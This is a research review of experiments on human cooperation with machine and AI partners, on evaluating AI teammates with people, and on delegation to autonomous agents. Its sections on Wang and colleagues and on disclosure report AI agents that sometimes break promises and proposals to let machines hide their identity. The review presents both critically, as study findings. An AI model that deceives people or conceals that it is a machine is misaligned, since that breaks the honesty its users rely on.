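In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) measured how much cooperation falls when people are told their partner is a machine. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma without messages, 350 with another person and 348 with the algorithm S++. About half the people in each group were told truthfully whether their partner was a person or a machine, and the rest were told the opposite. This design separates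 the effect of how a machine plays from the effect of what people think of machines.

People cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with the program S++ and 41 per cent with other people. Their cooperation with each other declined during the game, while their cooperation with S++ stayed steady. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less when they thought their partner was a machine, which more than cancelled the program's advantage. By the end, S++ did about as well as a human partner even when people knew it was a machine, but only because cooperation between people had fallen so far.

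Labeling the partner a machine made no detectable difference in the first round. From the second round on, people cooperated less with a supposed machine, whether it had just cooperated or defected. They still responded to its moves, and in the researchers' statistical model of the second round, the partner's previous move had about twice as large an effect as the label.

S++ may have contributed to the loss of cooperation when people knew it was a program. Its aspiration level fell as people defected, and fell further when they knew what it was, making S++ less likely to seek mutual cooperation. A program whose aspiration level fell more slowly might lose less cooperation.

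The researchers also tried to correct the bias by telling another 190 people that their partner was a bot but that people tend to do better if they treat it like a human. These people behaved much like those who had received no advice. One sentence of advice is a weak remedy, but playing 50 rounds did not remove the gap either.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that the public might agree in advance to let some machines hide what they are, because a machine that asked for permission during an interaction would reveal itself. They compare this to orchestras auditioning musicians out of sight to prevent discrimination, but accept that concealing a machine is harder to justify.

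### Distrust or exploitation?

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to be selfish, or because they expect it to cooperate and are happy to take advantage of it. The difference matters to a designer because evidence that the machine is cooperative should reduce distrust, but could tempt people more to exploit it.

Karpus and colleagues designed their one-shot games to tell these explanations apart. They told participants that the AI was being developed to reason like a human, and had it cooperate as often as people did in the same role. Participants also predicted what their partner would do. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, the Stag Hunt and the Trust game, in which the first player can end the encounter with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player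 gets nothing.

| Game and role | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

The second players in the Trust game provide the clearest evidence. They chose after learning that the first player had cooperated, so distrust could not explain their choices. Three-quarters cooperated with a person, giving up 30 points (60 cents) to be fair, but only a third did so with an AI.

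In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, people also expected about as much cooperation from an AI as from a person. Among those who expected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 71 per cent cooperated with a person and 54 per cent with an AI. In Chicken, the figures were 73 and 57 per cent. Distrust of the AI should have raised cooperation in Chicken, since the best response to a partner who won't yield is to yield. These gaps are less certain than the one in the Trust game. The overall differences in both games were significant in one-tailed tests (*p* = 0.028 and 0.025) but would be borderline in two-tailed tests.

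The Stag Hunt tests another explanation, that people want to beat machines. In that game, a player who defects against a cooperative partner earns more than the partner but less than by cooperating. The difference between 86 and 80 per cent was not significant, so a wish to beat machines can't be the main reason for the gaps in the other games.

In the Trust game, the first player may cooperate in the hope of getting 70 points instead of 30, so the second player may not feel they owe any gratitude. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed the Reciprocity game, in which one player hands the final decision back to the other and can't gain by doing so. The other player then chooses between $1 each and taking $2 while the kind partner gets nothing. The equal split was chosen by 43 per cent of players when the partner was a person and 22 per cent when it was an AI. Those who exploited the AI reported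 less guilt than those who exploited a person.

A wider review gives some support to this explanation. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, combined results from 146 studies in which human and artificial partners performed equally well. People were less generous and less morally engaged with artificial partners. For example, they gave them less when free to divide a sum of money. But they trusted both kinds of partner about equally.

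Zhou and colleagues also found no overall difference in strategic choices in economic games, which fits the other findings less well. This may be because such games differ in how much a player can gain by exploiting a partner. Karpus and colleagues would also have found a smaller gap if they had averaged the results for second players in the Trust game with those for first players and for the Stag Hunt.

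### Who receives the machine's money

*Social Preferences Towards Humans And Machines* (2022) reports that researchers differ widely in what they tell participants about a machine's earnings. In a test with 1,198 people, participants were much more considerate of a machine's payoff, and reciprocated more, when they knew that a person would receive the money than when they knew nobody would. They showed little concern for the machine's earnings when the instructions didn't mention them. A follow-up with 150 people suggests that, without this information, participants believed whatever suited their own interests. Vague instructions may therefore partly explain why people treated machines worse than humans in some other experiments.

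People sometimes cooperate less with a machine even when its earnings go to humans. When Karpus and colleagues repeated the Trust game and told some participants that the AI was earning money for an institution, people still exploited it. In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) used an artificial agent that acted on behalf of a person. People were as likely to cooperate with it as with a human player in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, but less likely in repeated ones, where they also more often defected while expecting their partner to cooperate.

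The one-shot result differs from that of Karpus and colleagues but resembles that of the 2019 experiment, in which the gap appeared only in the second round. Repetition can make cooperation more profitable, but it also gives a player time to learn that the partner cooperates and can be exploited.

### Differences between countries

Most of this evidence comes from Western participants. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants. In Japan, 66 per cent of second players in the Trust game cooperated with a person and 56 per cent with an AI, compared with 75 and 34 per cent in the United States. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 41 per cent of participants in Japan cooperated with a person and 42 per cent with an AI.

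People in Japan who had exploited a cooperative AI reported an average guilt of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. Guilt may explain some of the difference in behavior between the two countries, though the researchers had no prior hypothesis about this.

They conclude that the exploitation seen elsewhere is absent in Japan, but their data don't support so strong a claim. The ten-point gap in the Trust game in Japan was not significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real gap of that size. The difference between the two countries was significant in the Trust game but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma. de Melo and Terada (2019), in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, had also reported a bias against machines in both countries, and could reduce it by changing the ethnicity of the machine's virtual face. It is safer to conclude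 that the penalty is smaller in Japan, at least when people know that the machine has already cooperated.

### What conversation changes

Partners in the experiments described so far mostly played in silence. The strongest evidence against a general machine penalty comes from a laboratory experiment in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), which let people talk with GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI. The participants, 234 students at two British universities, played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. In each round, both players earned 30 points if they both cooperated and 17 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player nothing. After each round, there was an 80 per cent chance of another. The instructions stated when the partner was an AI chatbot, and each game used a new copy of the chatbot with no memory of earlier games.

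| Partner and communication | Participants | Rounds in which both players cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | 45% |
| AI, chat before the first round | 72 | 81% |
| AI, chat before every round | 54 | 83% |
| Person, chat before every round | 54 | 69% |

One chat at the start raised the human participants' cooperation rate from 49 to 84 per cent. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point more. With the same opportunities to chat, people cooperated about 8 points more with the AI than with another person, although this difference was borderline and had faded by the last three games. There was no sign that people who could talk to the AI cooperated less with it than with a person.

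In this game, cooperating throughout with a partner who never forgives a defection earns you 150 points on average, while defecting from the start earns 105. You still need to believe that the partner will cooperate, and a conversation can create that belief. About 40 per cent of participants played as if they had decided to defect every time when they could not chat, but almost none did when they could.

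People also used different strategies with the two kinds of partner. When they could chat before every round, their most common strategy was tit-for-tat with a person and unconditional cooperation with the AI. But partners defected so rarely that most people had little chance to show how they would respond, so many of those who seemed to cooperate unconditionally might have retaliated too.

No pairs of people played without chat, so the experiment can't show whether AI partners faced a penalty without conversation. People chatted with the AI at Lancaster, while the sessions without chat and those between people took place at Birmingham, so both main comparisons could partly reflect differences between the two groups of students. Anwar and Georgalos consider this unlikely because the groups were similar, and such differences would be a surprising explanation for a 35-point jump. They are a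 more serious concern for the 8-point difference between human and AI partners.

An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022) reports that around 60 to 80 per cent of people cooperated with a partner that proposed cooperation and kept its word, whether the partner was a person or an AI.

### Agreeable partners in one-off encounters

Talking helps less when partners will not meet again. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) had 1,152 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma with a new partner in each round. The players exchanged messages twice before choosing, and people knew whether their partner was a person or a machine. The researchers instructed one kind of language-model agent to help its partner and another to pursue only its own interest. A third, "fair" kind balanced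 its own interest with the common one, slightly favoring its own.

Participants cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated significantly less with the other two kinds, including the agents that always cooperated. They rated these helpful agents as more trustworthy and likable than human partners, so distrust again explains the result poorly. They were divided on whether other people would reward the agents' generosity or exploit it. They expected other participants to cooperate more with the fair agents, and this expectation was the best predictor of their own choices.

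People often broke their promises to cooperate in this setting. They reached an agreement to cooperate in 87.5 per cent of their encounters with fair agents, more than with any other partner, but broke 57 per cent of those agreements. They broke 45 per cent of agreements with other people and 68 per cent of those with the always-cooperative agents. In the repeated games with GPT-5.2, by contrast, people almost always kept their promises to cooperate. In those games, a person who broke a promise could lose the partner's cooperation for the rest of the game.

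The fair agents broke about 10 per cent of their own agreements, and Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated more with agents that occasionally did so. This is weak support for building an agent that sometimes lies. In their fitted formula, human cooperation rises from 32 per cent when an agent never breaks a promise to about 37 per cent when it breaks nearly one in five, then falls as it breaks more. The agents also differed in their instructions and messages, so the broken promises may not have caused this small increase. An agent could refuse to be exploited without lying, for example by promising to cooperate only under stated conditions.

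### How the language model plays

The results also depend on the model's behavior. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least nine out of ten games, with or without chat. It mostly played as if following tit-for-tat, and when cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that one conversation was enough because this predictability left later ones little to repair.

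However, GPT-5.2 punished defection for longer than people did. Anwar and Georgalos describe a similar result from Akata and colleagues (2025), who found that the earlier model GPT-4 tended not to forgive even a single defection in repeated games. It also did not respond to how likely the game was to continue, although that likelihood strongly influences whether people cooperate.

An unforgiving partner hurts both players when a person makes a mistake. In the game with GPT-5.2, a person who pressed the wrong button would gain 7 points in that round. If the partner then defected forever, the person would lose 13 points in each later round, of which there would be four on average, and the AI would lose just as much. A model that ignores the length of the game has the opposite weakness near the end, when it may keep cooperating with a partner who no longer has a reason to cooperate.

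### Machines in a group

In larger groups, people can also respond by rewarding or punishing individual members. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues studied this with nearly 2,000 people in groups of four (*Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, 2025). In each of 20 rounds, members decided how many tokens to put into a common pool, which the computer multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each token contributed therefore returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor. All the players were people, but the researchers told some groups that each participant's three partners were machines. Any difference between these groups and the others must therefore come from this belief and its effects on play.

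People who thought they were playing with machines contributed less. The average gap was probably between 2.4 and 4.0 tokens a round (the 95 per cent confidence interval). The gap persisted when members could see each other's contributions, when they could pay to reward each other and when they could pay to punish each other. When they could both reward and punish, there was no clear gap (the interval was −1.5 to 2.3 tokens).

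How people responded to rewards may be part of the explanation. When players could reward but not punish each other, those who had just received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to contribute less in the next round, as if testing how little they could give. This tendency disappeared when players could also punish, even though they used only about 4 per cent of their opportunities to do so. The researchers noticed this pattern after seeing the data, so it needs a separate test.

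The gap also closed partly because combining rewards and punishments brought no extra benefit in groups who knew their partners were people. Compared with using either alone, having both raised contributions by 1.8 tokens in the supposed machine groups. In the human groups, contributions fell by 1 token, a drop that could easily be chance. A designer who wants everyone to cooperate may therefore not want both tools in a group made up mostly of people.

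One machine among several people seems to cause less difficulty. Makovi and colleagues found no penalty in groups whose members thought only one or two of the others were machines. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) reports an experiment with 236 participants, in groups of three people and a bot that the researchers called either a human or an AI. Members received 100 tokens in each of ten rounds and saw only the group's total contribution.

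People's contributions depended on what they and the rest of the group had given in the previous round. The bot's label made no significant difference. The researchers could rule out an average effect of 5 tokens or more, which is a fairly tight limit, though 5 tokens is about an eighth of a typical contribution.

The bot's behavior also had no clear effect on how much people gave, whether it always contributed everything, copied the group's average or contributed nothing. Participants could not see its contributions, and two other people influenced the group's total. The experiment therefore shows that people responded to the group's behavior, but not that they would treat an identifiable machine like a person.

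### When to expect a penalty

The main results look less contradictory when the conditions are set side by side.

| Study | Encounters with the same partner | Could they talk? | Supposed machines | Was there a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpus and colleagues | One | No | One partner | Yes, where exploitation paid |
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | At least 50 | No | One partner | Yes, from the second round |
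| Wang and colleagues | One | Yes | One partner | Not with fair agents |
| Anwar and Georgalos | Five on average | Yes | One partner | No |
| Makovi and colleagues | 20 | No | All three partners | Yes, unless members could both reward and punish |
| Mutzner and colleagues | 10 | No | One of three partners | No |

Neither repeated play nor conversation is enough by itself to make people cooperate with a machine. People cooperated less with S++ over 50 silent rounds, and they exploited the talkative agents that always cooperated. Combining the two worked well with GPT-5.2, because people knew its planned moves and had something to lose if they didn't cooperate.

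In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) distinguish between responding to a partner's actions and feeling obliged to return its cooperation. People respond to a machine's actions much as they do to a person's, but many feel less obligation towards it. Telling people that their partner is a machine is therefore more likely to reduce cooperation that depends on conscience than cooperation that depends on self-interest.

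Some results don't fit any simple rule. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi and colleagues (2025) had 402 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma with partners labelled by gender and as either human or AI. According to Mutzner and colleagues, cooperation in that study did not differ significantly between human and AI partners. The experiments also span several years in which people became used to talking with AI, so familiarity, as well as conversation, may partly explain the more favorable recent results.

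A direct test would pair the same language model with four groups of people, varying whether it is honestly labeled as a machine and whether people can chat with it. Wang and colleagues came closest when they repeated their experiment without telling people what kind of partner they had. The main results stayed the same, which suggests that disclosure does little harm when an agent can explain itself and doesn't let people take advantage of it.

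This weakens the case for designers to hide that a partner is a machine. The clearest loss from disclosure occurred with a program that did not communicate, and letting it communicate is a more honest remedy than giving it a false identity. Designers should also tell people if another person will receive the machine's payoff. But an agent that meets each person only once needs some protection against exploitation, because people can like it, believe its promises and still take the larger payoff.

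## Testing a partner with people

Developers have to test an agent with people to find out whether it works with them, because its scores with copies of itself or simulated partners can't establish this. The result of a human test depends heavily on what developers compare the human-agent team with and what they measure.

### Choosing a comparison

Suppose a person and an AI deliver six soups per game when they cook together. The developer needs a person's solo score to tell whether the AI helps, scores from pairs of people to tell whether the AI is as good as a human partner, and the AI's solo score to tell whether the person adds anything.

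In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) define "human augmentation" as a human-AI pair doing better than the person alone, and "human–AI synergy" as the pair doing better than either the person or the AI alone. Augmentation may be all that matters if the law requires a person to make the final decision, but if the AI could do the job by itself, only synergy justifies adding a person for the sake of performance.

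In some tasks, a team can't be compared with a player working alone. Hanabi needs at least two players, and neither cook can serve a soup alone in Overcooked's Forced Coordination kitchen. For these tasks, pairs of people are the most useful comparison.

### Participants, rounds and order

People differ greatly in skill, so it is usually efficient to have each participant play with every partner and compare each person's own scores. A standard approximation for the number of participants needed is

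*n* ≈ 7.84 × (*s*/*d*)²,

where *d* is the smallest average difference worth detecting and *s* is the standard deviation of the participants' individual differences. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If *d* is 2 points and *s* is 4, the test needs 32 people. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 126. If separate groups play with each partner, and scores within each group also have a standard deviation of 4, even the 2-point difference takes 63 people per group.

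Extra games make each person's average more precise, but they don't replace extra people. Two people who play together also produce only one independent result, so Sheng and Paleja counted each of their two-person teams once.

A training method can produce good and bad agents by chance, so researchers need to test several agents to judge a method. Zhang and colleagues trained eight agents with each method and drew one at random for each participant. Their participants played only six games each, while Kang and colleagues asked each person to play 35 one-minute games to cover seven methods in five kitchens.

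The order of partners should be random or balanced across participants, because people improve with practice and the last partner would otherwise benefit. Sheng and Paleja randomised the order of partners but always used the kitchens in the same order. Their comparisons between partners are therefore fair, but a comparison between kitchens couldn't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of practice.

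Participants should not know which training method produced their partner. Whether they are told that it is a machine should depend on what users will know. It also helps to include a human partner in the same experiment. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), for example, 94 people each played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based program and two with a program that had learned by playing with the rule-based one.

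### What to measure

The table lists six common measures, using Overcooked as the example. The two ratings use statements from Kang and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Joint score | Average team score per game | A strong agent may earn most of it alone |
| Cross-play score | Average score over pairings of separately trained agents | The agents may share habits that people lack |
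| Collisions per delivery | Blocked moves divided by soups delivered | A partner that stands in a corner never collides |
| Person's share of the work | Person's deliveries divided by all deliveries | It ignores every step before the delivery |
| Rated fluency | Average agreement, from 1 to 7, that "The AI partner and I coordinated well as a team" | Beginners may not notice poor teamwork |
| Rated frustration | Average agreement, from 1 to 5, that "The agent's behavior was frustrating" | A demanding but useful partner may score badly |

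For *n* separately trained agents, the cross-play score is

XP = Σ<sub>*i*≠*j*</sub> S(*π*<sub>*i*</sub>, *π*<sub>*j*</sub>) / [*n*(*n* − 1)],

where S(*π*<sub>*i*</sub>, *π*<sub>*j*</sub>) is the average score when agent *i* plays with agent *j*. Ten agents give 90 pairings, counting each pair twice because the two players may start in different positions. The sum leaves out agents playing with their own copies.

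Dividing collisions by deliveries accounts for how much the team got done. A team with 12 collisions and six deliveries has two collisions per delivery, while a team with three collisions and one delivery has three per delivery, even though it collided fewer times. The ratio is undefined for a team that delivers nothing, so the developer must decide in advance how to treat such games.

Each partner's share of the work depends on which task the developer counts. If the person puts nine onions in the pots and the AI delivers the three resulting soups, the person did all of the loading but none of the deliveries, so it is safer to report both.

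### Equal scores, unequal preferences

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, showed that people can strongly dislike an AI partner even when they score as well with it as with another. They compared an other-play agent, which had learned to avoid arbitrary conventions, with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. The researchers expected people to score higher with the other-play agent and to prefer it.

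The 29 participants played a practice game, then three games with each agent, without being told which agent was which. They rated each game on 12 statements and compared the two agents directly at the end. The researchers balanced the order of the agents across participants. Scores improved between the first and second set of games, so a fixed order would have favored whichever agent came second.

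Scores did not differ significantly between the agents (*p* = 0.71). But participants significantly preferred SmartBot on seven of the eight final questions, including which agent they trusted more, which they understood better and which was the better player. Opinions were split on the eighth, mental workload. Some participants' comments suggest why workload is hard to interpret. They said playing with the other-play agent took little effort because they had given up trying to work with it. One complained that the agent threw away cards after being given information about them.

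Three participants scored 24 out of 25 in a game with the other-play agent. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with that agent, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three still expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Across all games, scores correlated only weakly (0.28) with participants' ratings of how well the game had gone, accounting for about 8 per cent of the variation in those ratings.

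The difference was larger among the 19 participants who considered themselves experienced at Hanabi. They rated the other-play agent worse than the other ten did, while both groups rated SmartBot about equally. SmartBot uses conventions that are common among human players, which may be why experienced players found it easier to follow.

The study shows that a developer can't infer people's preferences from the score. It used only one agent of each kind, so it can't show that people prefer rule-based partners in general. A non-significant difference in score also doesn't prove that the agents were equally good, especially with 29 people.

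A larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), supports this. In it, 241 people played Hanabi with agents from a pool of eight. The team's final score only weakly predicted how much people liked an agent. Better predictors included how varied the agent's actions were and how often it made plainly good or bad moves, such as discarding a card it knew it could play. A few such mistakes may barely lower the final score but still convince a person that the partner is unreliable.

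### A level score with changing roles

A score can also stay the same while people change how they work. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) showed this in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, using tools they had built to run such experiments online. They trained a self-play agent in Overcooked's Cramped Room. The final data covered 23 people who each played 20 rounds with the agent and 18 pairs of people who played 20 rounds together.

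The agent averaged about 7.5 dishes per round with a copy of itself and substantially fewer with people. Pairs of people improved steadily over the 20 rounds. Teams of a person and the agent showed no significant change, but the person's share of the deliveries rose.

McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people probably kept learning, but that their progress didn't affect the score because the agent could do most of the task itself. A developer who looked only at the score might conclude that people had learned nothing. People also seemed to prefer delivering dishes to loading onions, so their rising share of deliveries may reflect a switch between jobs more than extra work. Counting onions as well as deliveries would help separate the two.

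The comparison with human pairs is weaker because McDonald and Gonzalez recruited the two groups separately. They also excluded six of the 29 people who played with the agent, but two of the 20 human pairs, for inactivity or leaving the page. If people who disliked the agent were more likely to stop playing, the exclusions would make the agent look better. Participants paired with the agent first saw a simulated waiting room, so some may have thought they were playing with a person. McDonald and Gonzalez present the experiment as a demonstration of their tools, not as a definitive psychological study.

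### How well stand-ins predict people

Testing with people is slow, so developers usually test agents with human proxies first. These tests can work well for identifying a clear winner. Kang and colleagues' method came first in all five kitchens with both proxies and people, and Zhang and colleagues' method came first on average with both.

Proxies are less reliable for estimating the size of an advantage. Carroll and colleagues' proxy-trained agent had a smaller lead with people than with a proxy. Sheng and Paleja tried a newer kind of proxy, instructing the language model GPT-5-mini to play as an agreeable, extraverted or neurotic partner. In the two-player Pipeline kitchen, their steering agent scored 107 per cent more than its rival MEP with these partners, but only 16 per cent more with people. An ordinary simulation without the personalities gave a closer estimate, with an advantage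 of 17 per cent.

The scores with language-model partners may also have put the rival agents in the wrong order. On average across kitchens and team sizes, these partners scored more with GAMMA than with MEP (159 points versus 134), but people scored more with MEP in the two settings where Sheng and Paleja found significant advantages for their own agent.

Such errors occur partly because many proxies are trained on little data. Zhang and colleagues trained each test proxy on only three to five recorded games per kitchen. Because such proxies don't learn as they play, they can't reproduce the improvement that McDonald and Gonzalez saw in human pairs. Researchers also can't ask them whether a partner is frustrating.

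Scores between AI agents are an even less certain guide to how well an agent will play with people. In the 2025 Hanabi study, one agent averaged 24.2 points with its copy and 23.9 with agents trained by the same method, but 13.5 with a varied pool of programs. A cross-play score therefore means little unless the developer states who the partners were. Even then, it may not predict scores with people. In published results that Siu and colleagues collected in 2021, a learning agent scored 21.1 points in cross-play and 9.2 with people, while an older rule-based program, Intentional AI, scored 13.8 and 15.0. Different researchers ran these tests under different conditions, but the agent that did much better in cross-play did much worse with people.

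Before relying on a proxy, a developer should therefore test several agents with both the proxy and people, and compare the rankings. Some of the agents should be mediocre, because a proxy that can only identify the best agent won't help to choose between the others.

### When a pair beats its better member

Games are a small part of the evidence on people working with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most involved decisions, such as classifying images or spotting fake reviews. Every experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

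To compare different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for sample size. A *g* of 0.5 means one average is half a standard deviation higher than the other.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the system updates itself as new experiments appear. The table shows both sets of results, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

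| The pair compared with | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of the person and the AI | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

In both analyses, AI helped people on average, but the pair did worse than its better member working alone. The two analyses share almost no studies, which makes the pattern more convincing. The gap between the pair and its better member may be slightly exaggerated, because choosing the better member after seeing the scores favors whichever was lucky. The intervals overlap widely, so the drop from −0.23 to −0.35 is not good evidence that teamwork has become worse.

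The 2024 averages conceal a large difference. When the person was better alone, the pair beat both members (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better alone, the pair fell short of the AI (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
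| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. With the hotel reviews, people in effect introduced four more errors per hundred answers than they corrected. If Vaccaro and colleagues are right, human-AI pairs will more often do worse than the AI alone as models improve, unless people and AI divide the work differently.

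The effect of pairing also depended on the type of task. Pairing reduced performance in decision tasks (*g* = −0.27) and may have improved it in creative ones (*g* = 0.19). The creative estimate is based on only 34 results, and the true effect could be zero, but the difference between the two types of task was significant.

The 2026 analysis gives some support to dividing the work between the person and the AI. Pairs that did so performed better relative to both the person alone and the better member alone. The 2024 analysis had found no significant effect, but only three of its experiments assigned separate subtasks in advance. The newer result comes from comparing different experiments, without a correction for the number of comparisons, so it justifies testing the idea but doesn't prove that it works. The results also differ on explanations from the AI, which made no significant difference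 in the 2024 analysis but were associated with larger gains over the person alone in the 2026 one.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis included a measurement of the AI working alone. For the rest, there is no way to tell whether the person improved on what the AI would have done. The results also vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor predictor of how any particular product will perform.

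Most experiments are short, but an assistant's effect on skills or on an organisation may take months to appear. Field experiments, which randomly assign tools to people doing real work, can follow such effects for longer. The 2026 analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it leaves out preprints such as *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025), a set of field experiments on teamwork.

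### Reading a table of results

Suppose a developer tests an AI cook in a kitchen where one cook can do every job. Forty people each play ten games alone and ten with the AI, in random order. Another 40 people play ten games in pairs, and the AI also plays alone. All the figures are invented.

| Who cooks | Soups per game | Advantage of person with AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 4.0 | 2.4 (1.9 to 2.9) |
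| Two people | 6.2 | 0.2 (−0.6 to 1.0) |
| AI alone | 7.0 | −0.6 (−1.0 to −0.2) |
| Person with AI | 6.4 | |

The developer can conclude that the AI helps a person who would otherwise cook alone. Much of this help may come from having a second cook, since two people also deliver 2.2 more soups than one person does. The AI may be slightly better or slightly worse than a human partner. The developer can call them equivalent only if a difference of one soup per game is too small to matter.

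The AI and a person together deliver about 0.6 fewer soups per game than the AI alone. That would be true even if the person made 35 per cent of the deliveries, or about 2.2 soups. The person's share shows only how the work was divided, so measuring what the person added requires comparing the team's total with what the AI delivers alone.

If only the number of soups matters and the AI can safely run the kitchen, the developer should let it work alone. If a person has to be there to check the food or deal with customers, the AI is still worth having. The table can't show whether people enjoy working with it, so the developer also needs the ratings.

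Averages over ten games can hide learning. If the mixed teams delivered 5.8 soups in the first five games and 7.0 in the last five, the loss came from the early games, and longer practice might remove it. Even then, the pair would only have matched the AI working alone. To look for synergy, the developer could give the person and the AI separate jobs and test again whether the pair outscores the AI alone.

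## What changes when a machine acts on a person's behalf

In most of the experiments so far, the machine was an independent player. Many deployed systems instead act for a person who bears the consequences. A driver who makes room for a self-driving car does its passenger a favor, and a seller who out-negotiates an AI assistant costs its user money.

A person who delegates usually chooses in advance. The owner or the manufacturer picks one rule for every car that wants to merge, rather than deciding each time whether to let a car in. If many delegates run the same model, their choices also stop being independent. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), drivers received a forecast about what other drivers would do. The agents tended to react alike and stayed off the less-crowded road, while people's reactions varied more. Avoiding a road that others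 may crowd is sensible for one driver, but not when most of the others reason the same way. When 15 of the 20 drivers were agents, journeys averaged 44 minutes for the people and 80 for the agents. In groups of only agents, the average was about 96 minutes.

Delegation also divides responsibility. A passenger may choose among settings that someone else decided to offer. The U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* notes that several parties are likely to share the decision about how to program such machines.

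### Choosing before the journey

Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch (2019) tested whether people choose differently when they instruct a machine beforehand. The study had 1,225 volunteers, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). Participants faced a social dilemma over whether to leave a car's air conditioning on, which makes the driver more comfortable but uses energy and causes environmental harm that everyone shares. They either made the choice as drivers or programmed an autonomous vehicle to make it for them.

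People who programmed the vehicle were significantly more likely to turn the air conditioning off, however selfish or selfless they considered themselves, according to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* The researchers think this is because a driver feels the heat now, while someone writing a rule for later focuses less on the immediate reward and more on the wider effects. Gratch said the result surprised the team.

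Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* summarises the five experiments. The second supported the explanation about short-term rewards. The third let participants reprogram their vehicles during the interaction, and they still cooperated more, so the effect doesn't depend on the program being fixed. In the fourth, participants adjusted their programs according to how the others had behaved. The fifth found the same effect in an abstract dilemma without cars.

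*The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* also reports more cooperation among people who programmed a vehicle in advance. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports a similar effect in a game where players share the risk of a loss and can contribute to prevent it.

Cooperating in the air-conditioning dilemma means giving up a little comfort in an imaginary car, which is easier than giving up time on a real commute. The participants also programmed vehicles for themselves. A manufacturer also chooses in advance, but it has to sell its cars, so the experiments don't show that it would choose as generously as the participants did.

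### Assistance that removes the reason to give way

A driver with partial automation still chooses in the moment, but the machine may step in at the end. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) studied this in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, using small robot cars that people drove over the internet. Two cars approached each other on a single road, and a car that left the road to let the other pass lost 75 per cent of its speed. Each pair played ten rounds, and players could each earn up to $1.50 a round by reaching the goal quickly.

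The main experiment had 240 participants. Some drove manually, and others had autobraking, which stopped the car once when it came close to an obstacle, autosteering, which swerved at the last moment, or both. Half the pairs could also send each other two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table shows how often players gave way as part of a turn-taking sequence.

| Assistance | Took turns, no messages | Took turns, with messages |
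|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Autobraking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Autosteering | 0% | 0% |
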